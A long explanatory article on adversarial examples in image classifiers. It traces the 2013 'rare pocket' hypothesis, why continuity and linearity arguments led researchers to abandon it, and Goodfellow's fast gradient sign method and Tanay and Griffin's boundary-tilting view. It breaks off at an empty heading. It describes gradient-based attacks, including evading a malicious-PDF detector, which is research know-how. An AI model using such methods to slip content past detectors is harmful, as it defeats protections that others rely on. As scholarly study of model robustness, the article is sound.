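# Adversarial examples and the rare-pocket hypothesis: what was believed and why it was given up

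## What an adversarial example is and how a classifier divides its input space

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, even though the model classified the original correctly. In the standard case, a program alters a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a network that had labelled the photograph correctly now labels it "ostrich". *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported such images for several deep neural networks and suggested that they sit in rare pockets scattered through the space of possible images. Later work replaced that view with one in which adversarial examples fill broad regions of the space.

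The meaning of the term "adversarial example" has shifted. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recalls coining it while helping to write the 2013 paper, and notes that Battista Biggio and colleagues had published similar attacks earlier that year. Goodfellow came to prefer a wider definition, which covers any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it is a small change to a clean original. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses a definition closer to the older one, in which an adversarial example resembles the original sample by some measure of distance but changes the model's prediction in the way the attacker wants. The argument about pockets and regions depends on the older sense, because it concerns the inputs around an image that the model classifies correctly.

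### Images as points, classifiers as maps

A grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 784 dimensions, called the input space. Moving the point along one axis brightens or darkens a single pixel, and moving it diagonally changes many pixels at once.

Most of the experiments on this subject use one of three image collections:

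- MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, which LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, offer at 28 by 28 pixels.
- CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes, has 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. At 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, each is a point in 3,072 dimensions.
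- ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs from the web. The yearly challenge built on it, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, document, uses 1,000 classes and more than a million labelled images. Networks commonly take them in at 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 150,528 dimensions.

A classifier is a function that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to every point in its input space. This divides the space into regions, one for each label, though a region may consist of several separate pieces. The surface where regions meet is the decision boundary, which has one dimension fewer than the input space (783 in a space of 784 dimensions). Most networks compute a score for every class and output the class with the highest score, so their decision boundary is the set of points where the top two scores tie.

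There are 256<sup>784</sup> possible 8-bit images of MNIST size, a number with 1,889 digits, and nearly all of them look like static. The classifier gives every one of them a label. Training pushes it towards the right label on the 60,000 training images, and the resulting function determines the labels of all the others.

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. It is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes with each input value. If the entry for one pixel is 0.5, raising that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.005, and the effects of small changes to many pixels approximately add up. A computer can calculate all 150,528 entries for an ImageNet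 input with one forward pass through the network, which computes the output, and one backward pass, which traces the loss back to the pixels, so it doesn't need a separate pass for each entry.

### Measuring a change

The perturbation is what the attacker adds to the original input. Like the input, it is a list with one number per pixel value. Calling it small requires a measure of size, called a norm, and most of this literature uses one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any single pixel value.

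Which of two perturbations is smaller can depend on the norm. In an MNIST digit with brightness running from 0 to 1 (full ink), changing three pixels by 0.1, −0.2 and 0.2 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.2. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 instead, some up and some down, gives a smaller ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 but a larger ℓ2 norm of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8.

An ℓ2 distance of 2.8 is large on MNIST. Goodfellow searched for the closest pair of digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many of them resemble 7s, and found a 4 and a 9 only 2.83 apart. Random noise of at most 0.3 per pixel moved the same 4 by 4.8 and left it clearly a 4. Harmless noise can therefore be a larger change in ℓ2 than turning one digit into another. In ℓ∞ the order is correct for this example, since the noise measures 0.3 and the nearest digit of another class is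 0.76 away. Goodfellow offers the example as a reason to avoid ℓ2 for such tests, though it covers one digit on one dataset and the other norms do better elsewhere.

The budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation size that the attacker may use. With it the definition becomes exact. In the form that Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives, an adversarial example for an input x with correct label y is a point x + δ such that

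‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y,

where f is the classifier and the bars stand for the chosen norm. All the points within budget form a ball around x. In ℓ2 it is a round ball, and in ℓ∞ it is a box with x at the centre.

A budget means nothing without its norm and its pixel scale. Digital images commonly store 8 bits per value, so the finest step is 1/255 of the range, or about 0.004 when values run from 0 to 1. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attacked the ImageNet network GoogLeNet with a budget of 0.007 in ℓ∞, which sounds like nearly two steps but was one, because that network rescales its pixels. Dimension matters as well. The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in ℓ∞, and the same allowance per pixel covers very different straight-line distances on the three datasets:

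| Dataset | Values per image | ℓ∞ norm if every value moves by 8/255 | ℓ2 norm of the same change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.031 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.031 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.031 | 12.2 |

Researchers who set a budget assume that no change within it alters what the picture really shows. They need this assumption because they cannot ask a person to label each altered image, so they give every image within the budget the original's label. For Goodfellow, the budget's whole purpose is to keep the true class the same, so it should be as large as that allows, whether or not people can see the change. In 2013, however, it was the invisibility of the changes that caught people's attention.

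### The puzzle of 2013

Until the early 2010s, image classifiers made mistakes too often for the mistakes to be interesting, but their accuracy then improved quickly. The network AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet challenge with a top-5 error of 15.3%, so the right label was missing from its five best guesses for about one image in seven. LeCun and colleagues list an error rate of 0.23% on MNIST for a committee of 35 networks from the same year. Goodfellow dates the first "human-level" scores on several benchmarks to about 2013, but cautions that the benchmarks are poorly suited to comparisons with humans.

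For every network and every sample they tried, Szegedy and colleagues could produce a misclassified image very close to the original. Most people had expected a network this accurate to withstand slight changes to a photograph's pixels, because such changes do not turn a dog into something else and the network could already recognise dogs in new photographs. Szegedy and colleagues measured the distortion as a root-mean-square change per pixel, which is the ℓ2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixels. For 64 AlexNet examples it averaged 0.0065, less than two grey levels out of 255, and the altered photographs looked the same as the originals.

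On MNIST, a small network with two hidden layers misclassified 1.54% of the test digits. An average distortion of 0.065, tailored to that network, reduced its accuracy on the training digits from 100% to zero. The ℓ2 size of that distortion is about 1.8, well below the distance of 2.83 between the closest 4 and 9. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a larger change than the tailored one, caused no errors on the same network. Even with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable, accuracy was 51% in the sample that the paper illustrates.

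So a network could classify nearly every new digit correctly and still misclassify some image close to every digit. Both can be true because test accuracy is an average over points drawn from the same source as the training set, and the space just around those points could be full of errors that never appear in the test. This does not explain why both are true, or what the set of errors near an image looks like. The rare-pocket hypothesis was a first attempt at an answer.

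### Existence, chance and cost

"Adversarial examples are hard to find" could mean at least three things: that many images have none within the budget, that a random change is unlikely to hit one, or that a deliberate search takes a great deal of computation. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using evidence about one of these claims to judge another.

An adversarial example either exists somewhere in the ball around an image or does not. Zhao expresses this using the local robust radius of x, the shortest distance one must move from x to change the label. A correctly classified image has an adversarial example when the budget exceeds that radius. Finding one proves that it exists, but a failed search does not prove that there are none, since a better method might succeed. For this reason, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) treats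 the share of test images that withstand a set of attacks as an upper bound on true robust accuracy, the share with no adversarial example in the ball. Ruling one out requires a mathematical proof that covers every point in the ball.

*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) uses the probability that a prediction stays the same under a random perturbation, which is one minus the chance of a random hit. The older *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) uses a distance instead, the radius of the largest sphere around x on which random points keep x's label with high probability. Both measures depend on how the noise is drawn, and a reported probability is incomplete without the type and size of the noise, just as a perturbation budget is incomplete without its norm.

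The computation needed to find an adversarial example, counted in passes through the network, depends on the search method and the attacker's access. An attacker who has the network can compute gradients, while one who can only submit images and read the labels cannot compute them directly.

Some inferences between the three are sound. If a random change succeeds with nonzero probability p, an adversarial example exists, and blind sampling finds one after about 1/p tries on average. This gives an upper limit on how many tries a search needs, and mistakes come from treating it as a lower limit too.

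An adversarial example can be very unlikely to arise by chance and still be easy to find. Suppose a classifier mislabels a certain MNIST digit only when each of the 784 pixels moves up or down by a set amount in one particular pattern. Random moves match the pattern with probability 2<sup>−784</sup>, or about one in 10<sup>236</sup>, so random sampling would almost certainly never find it. But if the loss also rises slightly with each pixel that moves in the right direction, the signs of the gradient give the whole pattern, and an attacker can find it with one backward pass. If the loss had no such slope and the pattern were hidden behind a cipher, the adversarial example would still exist and be just as likely to arise by chance, but the attacker would have no feasible way to find it.

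The cipher is relevant because its key always exists, and its security depends on how hard the key is to find. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) starts from the observation that theorems on the existence of adversarial examples leave open whether an attacker with limited computing power can find them. It shows that such an attacker can succeed against a classifier if the inputs come from a product distribution (each coordinate drawn independently) and the classifier has some fixed rate of error to begin with. Under those conditions, a polynomial-time attack can find adversarial examples by changing on the order of √n of the n coordinates. The result does not apply directly to photographs, whose coordinates are far from independent. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) notes that the result left open whether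 hardness might protect some other learning problem.

In real networks, most images can have an adversarial example nearby even though random perturbations very rarely produce one. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reports that two standard ImageNet networks, VGG19 and ResNet50, had an adversarial example at a small distance from most images. The experimenters then drew 2,000 random perturbations per image from a ball with ten times the radius of the successful attack, and at most 2.5% of the images were misclassified even once. If all 2,000 perturbations of an image fail, the chance that a random perturbation causes a misclassification is below about one in 700 by the usual statistical rule, but the test cannot distinguish one in ten thousand from one in 10<sup>236</sup>. It also doesn't show how much computation is needed to find an adversarial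 example, because the attack that succeeded on these images did not work by sampling.

Researchers still infer one of these properties from another. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, reason that if adversarial examples were frequent, a few samples of random noise would find one, whereas in practice attackers rely on the "sophisticated machinery of deep learning optimizers". They conclude that adversarial examples must be a small subset of the possible perturbations. The conclusion is right, but only the failure of noise supports it. An attacker with a gradient would use it to save time even if one random change in fifty succeeded. A small subset also need not be scattered. In the same paper's analysis, a fixed volume of adversarial points can be a compact ball at the edge of the budget or a thin filament reaching in towards the image,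 so even the exact chance of a random hit would not determine the region's shape.

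## The rare-pocket view: what was proposed in 2013 and how it was received

The idea that adversarial examples lie in rare, scattered pockets comes from two passages in a paper that Szegedy and colleagues posted on 21 December 2013 and had revised three times by the following February. They offered it as a guess, and two of them rejected it within about a year.

In their account of the attack, Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that are hard to find efficiently by random sampling around a given image. They were contrasting random sampling, which seldom reaches a pocket, with numerical optimisation, which reached one for every image they tried. Their optimisation method, the L-BFGS attack, repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the network's error while keeping the change small. Developers already distorted training images at random to make networks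 more robust, and Szegedy and colleagues expected that searching for the network's own mistakes would do this more efficiently. They never said that adversarial examples are hard to find for someone who uses the network itself to guide the search.

At the end of the paper, Szegedy and colleagues ask how a network that generalises well can fail on images that look just like the ones it gets right. A "possible explanation", they write, is that the set of adversarial inputs has extremely low probability, so a test set rarely or never contains one, yet is "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so nearly every test image has one close by. They add that they have no deep understanding of how often such inputs occur, and leave this to future research.

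The two passages describe slightly different things. A pocket is a small region with some volume, while a rational number is a single point with no volume. Later writers mostly treated the two descriptions as one hypothesis.

### Why pockets were a reasonable guess

Pockets would explain how a network could score so well on a test while misclassifying inputs very close to the test images. Suppose one in 100,000 inputs from a data source falls in a pocket. About nine out of ten test sets of 10,000 digits, the size of MNIST's, would then contain no such inputs, however close the pockets lie to the digits in the test set.

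The rare-pocket view also fitted the finding that random noise was harmless. If misclassified points had filled much of the space around each digit, the Gaussian noise that Szegedy and colleagues added should have produced some.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, read the 2013 paper as suggesting that the high nonlinearity of deep networks made the pockets possible. Each of a network's many layers applies a nonlinear transformation to the output of the one before, so the decision boundary can be very intricate.

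The appeal to extreme nonlinearity was weak from the start. As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, Szegedy and colleagues had also found, in the same paper, adversarial examples for softmax regression, a linear classifier with no hidden layers. This classifier's boundaries are flat and each class occupies a single convex region, which leaves no room for pockets. Extreme nonlinearity therefore could not be the whole explanation, although a defender could answer that linear classifiers have a different and milder problem, since Tanay and Griffin observe that the changes that fool them on MNIST are large enough for people to see.

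### A classifier that is wrong only on the rationals

A set of numbers is dense if every interval, however short, contains a member of it. The rational numbers (the fractions) are dense among the real numbers, yet they take up no length. One can list all the rationals and cover the first with an interval of length 0.1, the second with one of length 0.01, the third with one of length 0.001, and so on. The lengths add up to about 0.11, and starting with a shorter interval makes the total as small as one likes. A real number picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1 therefore has zero probability of being rational.

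Tanay and Griffin used this to build a toy classifier that fits the analogy. It classifies real numbers as positive or negative, and is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational one. On randomly chosen real numbers, it is right with probability 1.

The toy classifier correctly labels π positive. The fraction 3.1415 is less than 0.0001 away, and the classifier wrongly labels it negative. For a smaller budget, the fraction 3.14159265 is within 0.000000004 of π. Every number the classifier gets right has errors within any budget, and random testing will never find one. So a classifier can have perfect accuracy and still be vulnerable everywhere, which means the 2013 hypothesis is at least coherent.

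Tanay and Griffin object that it leaves out the mechanism. Why would training a deep network produce a rule anything like this one? The toy classifier has its strange errors because somebody wrote them into the definition. Nonlinearity allows a boundary to be complicated, but it gives no reason for the errors to be so thin, or so evenly spread that nearly every image has one beside it. (The analogy also has trouble with actual computers, which store numbers as finite binary fractions. All of these are rational, so a computer that ran the toy classifier on its stored numbers would get every one of them wrong.)

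### What continuity rules out

The toy classifier switches its answer infinitely often in every interval. The networks in these experiments cannot do that because they compute their scores with continuous functions, so a small enough change in the input changes the scores only slightly.

Suppose that x′ is an adversarial example, and let g be the score of the wrong class minus the score of the correct class. At x′ this difference has some positive value m, the margin. A Lipschitz constant for g is a number L such that, for any two inputs a and b,

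|g(a) − g(b)| ≤ L‖a − b‖.

The Lipschitz constant L caps how much g can change per unit of distance. Moving a distance r away from x′ can lower g by at most L × r, so g stays positive as long as r is less than m/L. The network therefore misclassifies every point in a ball of radius m/L around x′, provided that the true label doesn't change within that distance. With a margin m of 2 and a Lipschitz constant of 10, the radius is 0.2.

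An adversarial example with a positive margin thus cannot be an isolated point. It is surrounded by a ball of other errors, and because that ball has volume, the errors have nonzero probability under noise that reaches them. The errors also cannot be dense, because if the correct class leads by m at some image, no error lies within m/L of it. *Adversarial Examples*, a survey by Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), gives this radius, the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, as a lower bound on a classifier's robustness. Continuity therefore allows only a looser picture, in which thin pockets, each with some volume, lie near almost every image but not arbitrarily near.

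L determines how thin they could be. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper bound on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers can stretch the distance between two inputs. These bounds range from 2.75 to 11. Each layer acts on the output of the one before, so the bounds multiply, giving about 790,000 for the whole network. The difference between two scores can change up to √2 times as fast as the list of scores as a whole, which brings L to about 1.1 million.

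For an adversarial example with a margin of 10, the guaranteed ball then has an ℓ2 radius of about 0.000009. Changing one pixel by a single 8-bit step moves it 0.004 on the 0-to-1 scale, so the ball is too small to contain another 8-bit image. The average distortion that fooled AlexNet was about 2.5 on that scale.

The calculation gives a minimum size for the pockets, and the true size may be far larger. Multiplying the layers' bounds often gives a very loose result, as Serban and colleagues note. The differences that one layer stretches most are generally not the ones that the next layer stretches most. Szegedy and colleagues stressed that large bounds do not establish that adversarial examples exist, although small bounds would guarantee that there are none. In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi found the Lipschitz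 constant unpersuasive as an explanation because it is a global property. It is the network's steepest slope anywhere in the input space, which may occur nowhere near a photograph.

A pocket can also have a sizeable radius and still be very unlikely to contain a random point. In MNIST's 784 dimensions, a ball with a tenth of the budget's radius fills 10<sup>−784</sup> of the volume within the budget. Continuity therefore rules out the comparison with the rational numbers but not the pockets themselves, and their size had to be determined by experiment.

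### How readers took it

The first popular account of the paper, KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Have Deep Flaws?* (June 2014), presented the hypothesis without its hedges. Ran Bi, a master's student at New York University, introduced it with "The authors claimed" and left out both "possible explanation" and the admission of ignorance that followed. The article warned that adversarial examples could still occur despite their low probability, and asked readers to imagine such blind spots in security devices and banking systems.

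Others drew the opposite conclusion from the same picture. In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) recall that sceptics, whom they do not name, at first doubted that adversarial images mattered, on the grounds that the images were isolated points which only a guided procedure with complete access to the model could reach. Tabacof and Valle agreed that the geometry had practical consequences, since isolated images or very thin pockets would deserve much less worry than large, compact regions. If a pocket is thin enough, a little camera noise or file compression should move the image out of it.

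The best evidence that researchers held the view comes from Gu and Rigazio (2014). In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, they tried to make a network classify adversarial digits correctly by adding random noise to the digits or blurring them. They hoped this would push each input out of the network's "blind-spots", which they had "initially assumed to be small and localized". Neither treatment brought the error rate on adversarial digits down to the rate on clean ones, and they concluded that the blind spots were relatively large.

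Much of the early argument was not about the pockets. In a 2014 position paper, *On the Claim for the Existence of “Adversarial Examples” in Deep Learning*, Neocleous and Schizas called the discovery premature. Szegedy and colleagues had tested only feedforward networks, in which signals never loop back, and nobody had proved mathematically that all networks have such blind spots. That is a fair objection to a claim about every possible network, but the altered images are enough to prove that adversarial examples exist in the networks that were tested.

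Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student in San Diego, responded to the alarm in the press with an article on KDnuggets, *(Deep Learning’s Deep Flaws)’s Deep Flaws*. He argued that nearly every machine-learning method is vulnerable to inputs chosen by an adversary, so there was little reason to single out deep networks. He also doubted that attackers would often have the access to a model required to run the optimisation. He did not take into account the 2013 paper's finding that examples made for one network often fool another.

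Shalizi's notes from a November 2014 reading group at Carnegie Mellon University show participants testing the rational-number analogy. Martin Azizyan remarked that a classifier could be wrong on a dense set of inputs without any effect on its risk, which is its average error over the data. Shalizi agreed, but wished good luck to anyone who wanted to prove that there is "a countable dense subset of adversarial dogs". Another participant, David Choi, wondered whether adversarial examples might be a general feature of very high-dimensional spaces, which would explain them without rare pockets. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional body lies close to its surface, so unless a class region has a very large margin, most points in it will be close to some decision boundary.

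Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the rare-pocket view in December 2014. They described the earlier explanations as speculative and unnecessary, and wrote that space is "not full of pockets of adversarial examples that finely tile the reals". Two of the three, Ian Goodfellow and Christian Szegedy, had co-written the 2013 paper with five others.

In 2015 the correction reached a wider audience. Karpathy (2015), in *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, preferred the term "fooling subspaces" because "fooling images" wrongly suggests tiny points in image space, like the rationals along the real line. Goodfellow's list of misconceptions for KDnuggets, *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, includes the belief that adversarial examples are "hard to find, occurring in small pockets".

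His rebuttal of that myth is weaker than the case he had helped to make in the paper. He argues that a classifier gets most arbitrary points in input space wrong, and cites a network that labelled roughly 70% of random noise samples as horses, with high confidence. But those samples are nowhere near real photographs, so the figure doesn't rule out that the errors close to photographs sit in small pockets.

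It is hard to say how many people believed in the pockets. Apart from Bi's summary and Gu and Rigazio's remark, most accounts of the idea come from writers who were correcting it and may have made it sound firmer than it was. For example, "hard to find" omits Szegedy and colleagues' condition that the search be random. The rejection also didn't settle the matter for everyone. Serban and colleagues list pockets as the field's "initial hypothesis" and report its refutation, but a page later they write that whether adversarial examples occupy small or large sub-spaces "is not yet settled".

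### Researchers who never needed the hypothesis

People in computer security had been fooling classifiers for years without supposing that the errors were rare. Serban and colleagues trace this work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues defeated linear spam filters by changing the text of e-mails. Lowd and Meek later did the same.

Battista Biggio and colleagues came closest to the later attacks. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, presented in September 2013, three months before the paper by Szegedy and colleagues, they used gradients to evade support vector machines and neural networks. One target was a detector of malicious PDF files, which computes a score for each file and raises an alarm when the score is high enough. Biggio and colleagues started from a malicious file that the detector caught, computed how the score changed with each feature, and adjusted the features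 to lower the score until the file passed as harmless. They also considered an attacker who cannot see the detector, and who instead trains a substitute on similar data and uses the substitute's gradient. They tested the method on handwritten digits too.

They regarded an evading input as a point on the other side of the decision boundary, which could be reached by following the slope of the classifier's score. Plain gradient descent could get stuck in regions with little training data, so they added a term that drew the search towards known harmless samples. They treated these sparse regions as an obstacle for the attacker, whereas Szegedy and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples themselves lie in regions where data almost never occur.

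The security work did not refute the pockets in advance because the two groups were asking slightly different questions. A spammer can rewrite most of an e-mail, and a malicious file need not look like anything to a human reader. Serban and colleagues point out that early security researchers did not require the change to be small. It is unsurprising that a large change can move an input into another class. The puzzle of 2013 was that Szegedy and colleagues needed only a very small one. Still, Biggio and colleagues had shown that following an ordinary classifier's gradient leads to its mistakes, which fits poorly with the idea that the mistakes are scattered at random.

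### What the view predicts

The view, as proposed in 2013, was not definite enough to test. A more definite version is that the mislabelled regions near an image are small in every direction, scattered, and caused by irregularities in the particular network.

On the rare-pocket view, the gradient at the original image should be a poor guide to the nearest pocket, because it describes the slope at the starting point and the pocket is some way off. A search that recalculates its direction after every small step might still reach a pocket, as the L-BFGS attack did. A single long step along the first gradient should usually miss the pocket or overshoot it. Finding adversarial examples should therefore take a lot of computation, though far less than blind sampling would.

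If adversarial examples lie in rare pockets, they should also be fragile. A small random change to the image should restore the correct label, and so should moving somewhat further in the direction from the original image to the adversarial one. Gu and Rigazio relied on the first prediction when they tried to restore the correct labels of adversarial digits by adding noise.

If errors lie in rare pockets, different networks should rarely share them. Suppose errors fill a fraction p of the ball around an image for each of two networks, and their positions are unrelated. An adversarial example for one network then fools the other with probability p, the same as random noise. Szegedy and colleagues had found much more agreement than this, even between networks trained on different sets of images, and they suspected that the blind spots depended on the data "in a non-obvious way". A defender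 of the pockets must therefore also assume that the data somehow put them in the same places for different networks. Goodfellow and colleagues found this especially hard to believe if errors occur "only at very precise locations".

The rare-pocket view's clearest prediction is that random noise of the same size as a successful perturbation should almost never change the label, however many times it is drawn. But the same would be expected if a flat boundary lay just beyond the image, as Tanay and Griffin note, because a random change in a high-dimensional space seldom points towards the boundary.

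## The broad-region view: linear behaviour in many dimensions, and later variants

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an alternative to the pocket explanation that applies even to a classifier with a flat decision boundary. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. When there are many pixels, small changes to each can add up to a large change in the sum. The researchers argued that deep networks share this weakness because they behave too linearly, whereas the earlier guess was that they are too nonlinear.

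### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues start from the limited precision of digital images. A stored image cannot record changes smaller than one 8-bit step, so a sensible classifier should not treat two images differently because of such changes. A linear classifier with many inputs may be unable to follow this rule.

Its score for an image x with n pixel values is

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

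where the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by

w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ.

With a budget of ε in ℓ∞, each δᵢ lies between −ε and ε, so no term can exceed ε|wᵢ|. An attacker can reach this limit for every pixel at once, by raising each pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lowering each pixel that has a negative weight by ε. This perturbation is ε·sign(w). (The paper leaves out the ε at this step, but its result includes it.) The score then rises by

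ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the mean absolute weight. No other perturbation within the budget raises the score more, and reversing all the signs lowers it by the same amount.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. With a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and a budget of 0.25 per pixel, the score shifts by 0.25 × 0.01 × 784 = 1.96, although the average pixel contributes only 0.0025. In logistic regression, a common linear classifier, the score is the logarithm of the odds, so this shift would reduce confidence in the correct class from 80% to 36%.

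The budget applies to each pixel separately, so the shift grows with the number of pixels even though the budget stays the same. With the same mean weight and the 150,528 inputs of an ImageNet network, a budget of 0.0013, a third of one 8-bit step, would be enough for a shift of 1.96. Goodfellow and colleagues call the effect "accidental steganography", after hiding a message inside an innocent-looking picture. The classifier responds to the signal that best matches its weights, even when other signals in the image are far stronger.

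### Why a deep network might behave the same way

Designers build deep networks largely from linear or nearly linear parts because these make training easier. Training passes gradients backwards through the layers, and a unit whose output has levelled off passes back almost nothing. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The maxout unit, which Goodfellow and colleagues used in many of their experiments, outputs the largest of several linear functions. Older sigmoid units have an S-shaped response, and practitioners tune them to stay on the steep, almost straight part in the middle. In a ReLU network, the class scores are an exactly linear function of the pixels as long as changes to the image don't switch any unit on or off.

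If the network is roughly linear around an image, the gradient there acts like the weights of a linear model, and its signs give nearly the best perturbation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) perturbs the image in a single step using these signs, and its success against several kinds of network was the main evidence for the linear explanation.

Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked a nonlinear model, a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored template. The network misclassified 55.4% of the attacked MNIST digits, but its average confidence in these mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. The researchers then tried to build deeper networks from similar units, but every one that was nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error on its own training set. They concluded that models that are easy to optimize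 are also easy to perturb.

They did not think deep networks were bound to have this weakness. A linear classifier cannot keep its output constant around each training image and still give different outputs for different images. A network with enough units in a hidden layer can, but ordinary training does not require it to.

The success of a one-step attack shows that the gradient remains a useful guide for some distance from the image. Most of the later argument is about why the score changes so steeply along the gradient, which that success doesn't explain.

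### Direction and exact position

Suppose the MNIST classifier in the example has equally large weights and gives an image a score of 0.9, which the attacker wants to push below zero. The full perturbation lowers the score by 1.96. An attacker who gets the sign wrong on a quarter of the pixels, 196 out of 784, still lowers it by 0.98 and succeeds. The attacker can also add any change whose weighted sum is zero without changing the score, and there are 783 independent directions for such changes. The adversarial examples are among the misclassified points, which fill the whole region on the far side of a flat boundary.

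On the linear view, an attacker does not have to hit a precise spot. The direction "need only have positive dot product with the gradient", as Goodfellow and colleagues put it, and the step must be large enough. Going further in the same direction keeps the image in the wrong class, whereas on the rare-pocket view it should soon return it to the right one. In a real network the gradient changes along the way, so one has to measure how far the region extends.

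### Tanay and Griffin's objection

Tanay and Griffin agree that the shift grows with the number of pixels. But they argue that the score grows in the same proportion if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, so extra dimensions give the attacker no advantage.

To test this, they trained two linear support vector machines, which look for the flat boundary with the widest gap between two classes, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. One was trained on the usual 28 by 28 pixel images and the other on the same images enlarged to 200 by 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Misclassifying 99% of the test digits took a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both are a root-mean-square change of 0.16 per pixel, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

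They also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The images are 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and to weight every pixel on the right about equally. An attacker must turn the right half grey to reach the classifier's boundary, and a person would also say that such an image is halfway between the classes.

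The formula εmn still holds here. With a weight of 1 for each of the 5,000 pixels on the right, a black half scores 0, a white half scores 5,000, and the boundary lies at 2,500. A budget of 0.25 shifts the score by 1,250. This is more than 600 times the shift in the MNIST example, but it covers only half the distance to the boundary. Linear behaviour in many dimensions is therefore not sufficient for adversarial examples. The shift must also be larger than the distance between the image's score and the boundary.

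Tanay and Griffin attribute this distance to the angle of the boundary. A sheet of paper with crosses on the left half and circles on the right can illustrate this, with a pane of glass cutting through the paper along the middle line. The glass separates the crosses from the circles whether it stands upright or leans until it almost touches the paper. When it leans that far, every mark is only a short vertical distance from the glass, although the marks themselves all lie at the same height.

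Real images vary a great deal in some directions of input space and hardly at all in others, so they lie close to a sheet. A boundary can tilt towards this sheet along the directions of low variance with almost no loss of accuracy. If a boundary perpendicular to the sheet is at distance 1 from a point on it, tilting the boundary by an angle θ reduces the distance to cos θ, which approaches zero as the angle approaches 90°. In Tanay and Griffin's calculation, the variance of the data is a million times smaller along one direction than along the other. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of the data but brings the boundary about six times closer to a point on the sheet.

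Tanay and Griffin attribute the boundary's tilt to overfitting. They replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white problem with pure noise. With a suitable penalty on large weights (a form of regularisation), the classifier's boundary tilted little and it had only very weak adversarial examples. Without the penalty, the boundary tilted by 97% of a right angle to fit every noise image in the training set. The perturbations that fooled this classifier were barely visible and looked like noise, as they do for deep networks. On the 3s and 7s, the tilt rose from about 5% to 92% of a right angle as they weakened the penalty, and the test error was lowest at intermediate tilts.

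Their experiments are all on linear classifiers. Because the perturbations look alike, they hypothesise that deep networks have a nonlinear version of the same tilt.

None of this supports the rare-pocket hypothesis. A tilted boundary is still flat, and the misclassified points still fill the whole space beyond it. Tanay and Griffin point out that their explanation, unlike the rare-pocket hypothesis, needs no nonlinearity. They dispute the cause that Goodfellow and colleagues gave for adversarial examples, but their account still places the examples in a broad region.

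The linear explanation can also be defended against the argument from constant ratios. The ratio stays constant only if each added pixel provides as much evidence about the class as the old ones did. This is true of an enlarged digit, where each new pixel mostly repeats its neighbours. But if the weights look like noise and bear little relation to the image, the contributions to the original score largely cancel. Their sum then grows only as the square root of the number of pixels, and the attacker's contributions grow faster because they never cancel. Tanay and Griffin also found noise-like weights in their most tilted classifiers, so the two explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests.

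### A test with larger pictures

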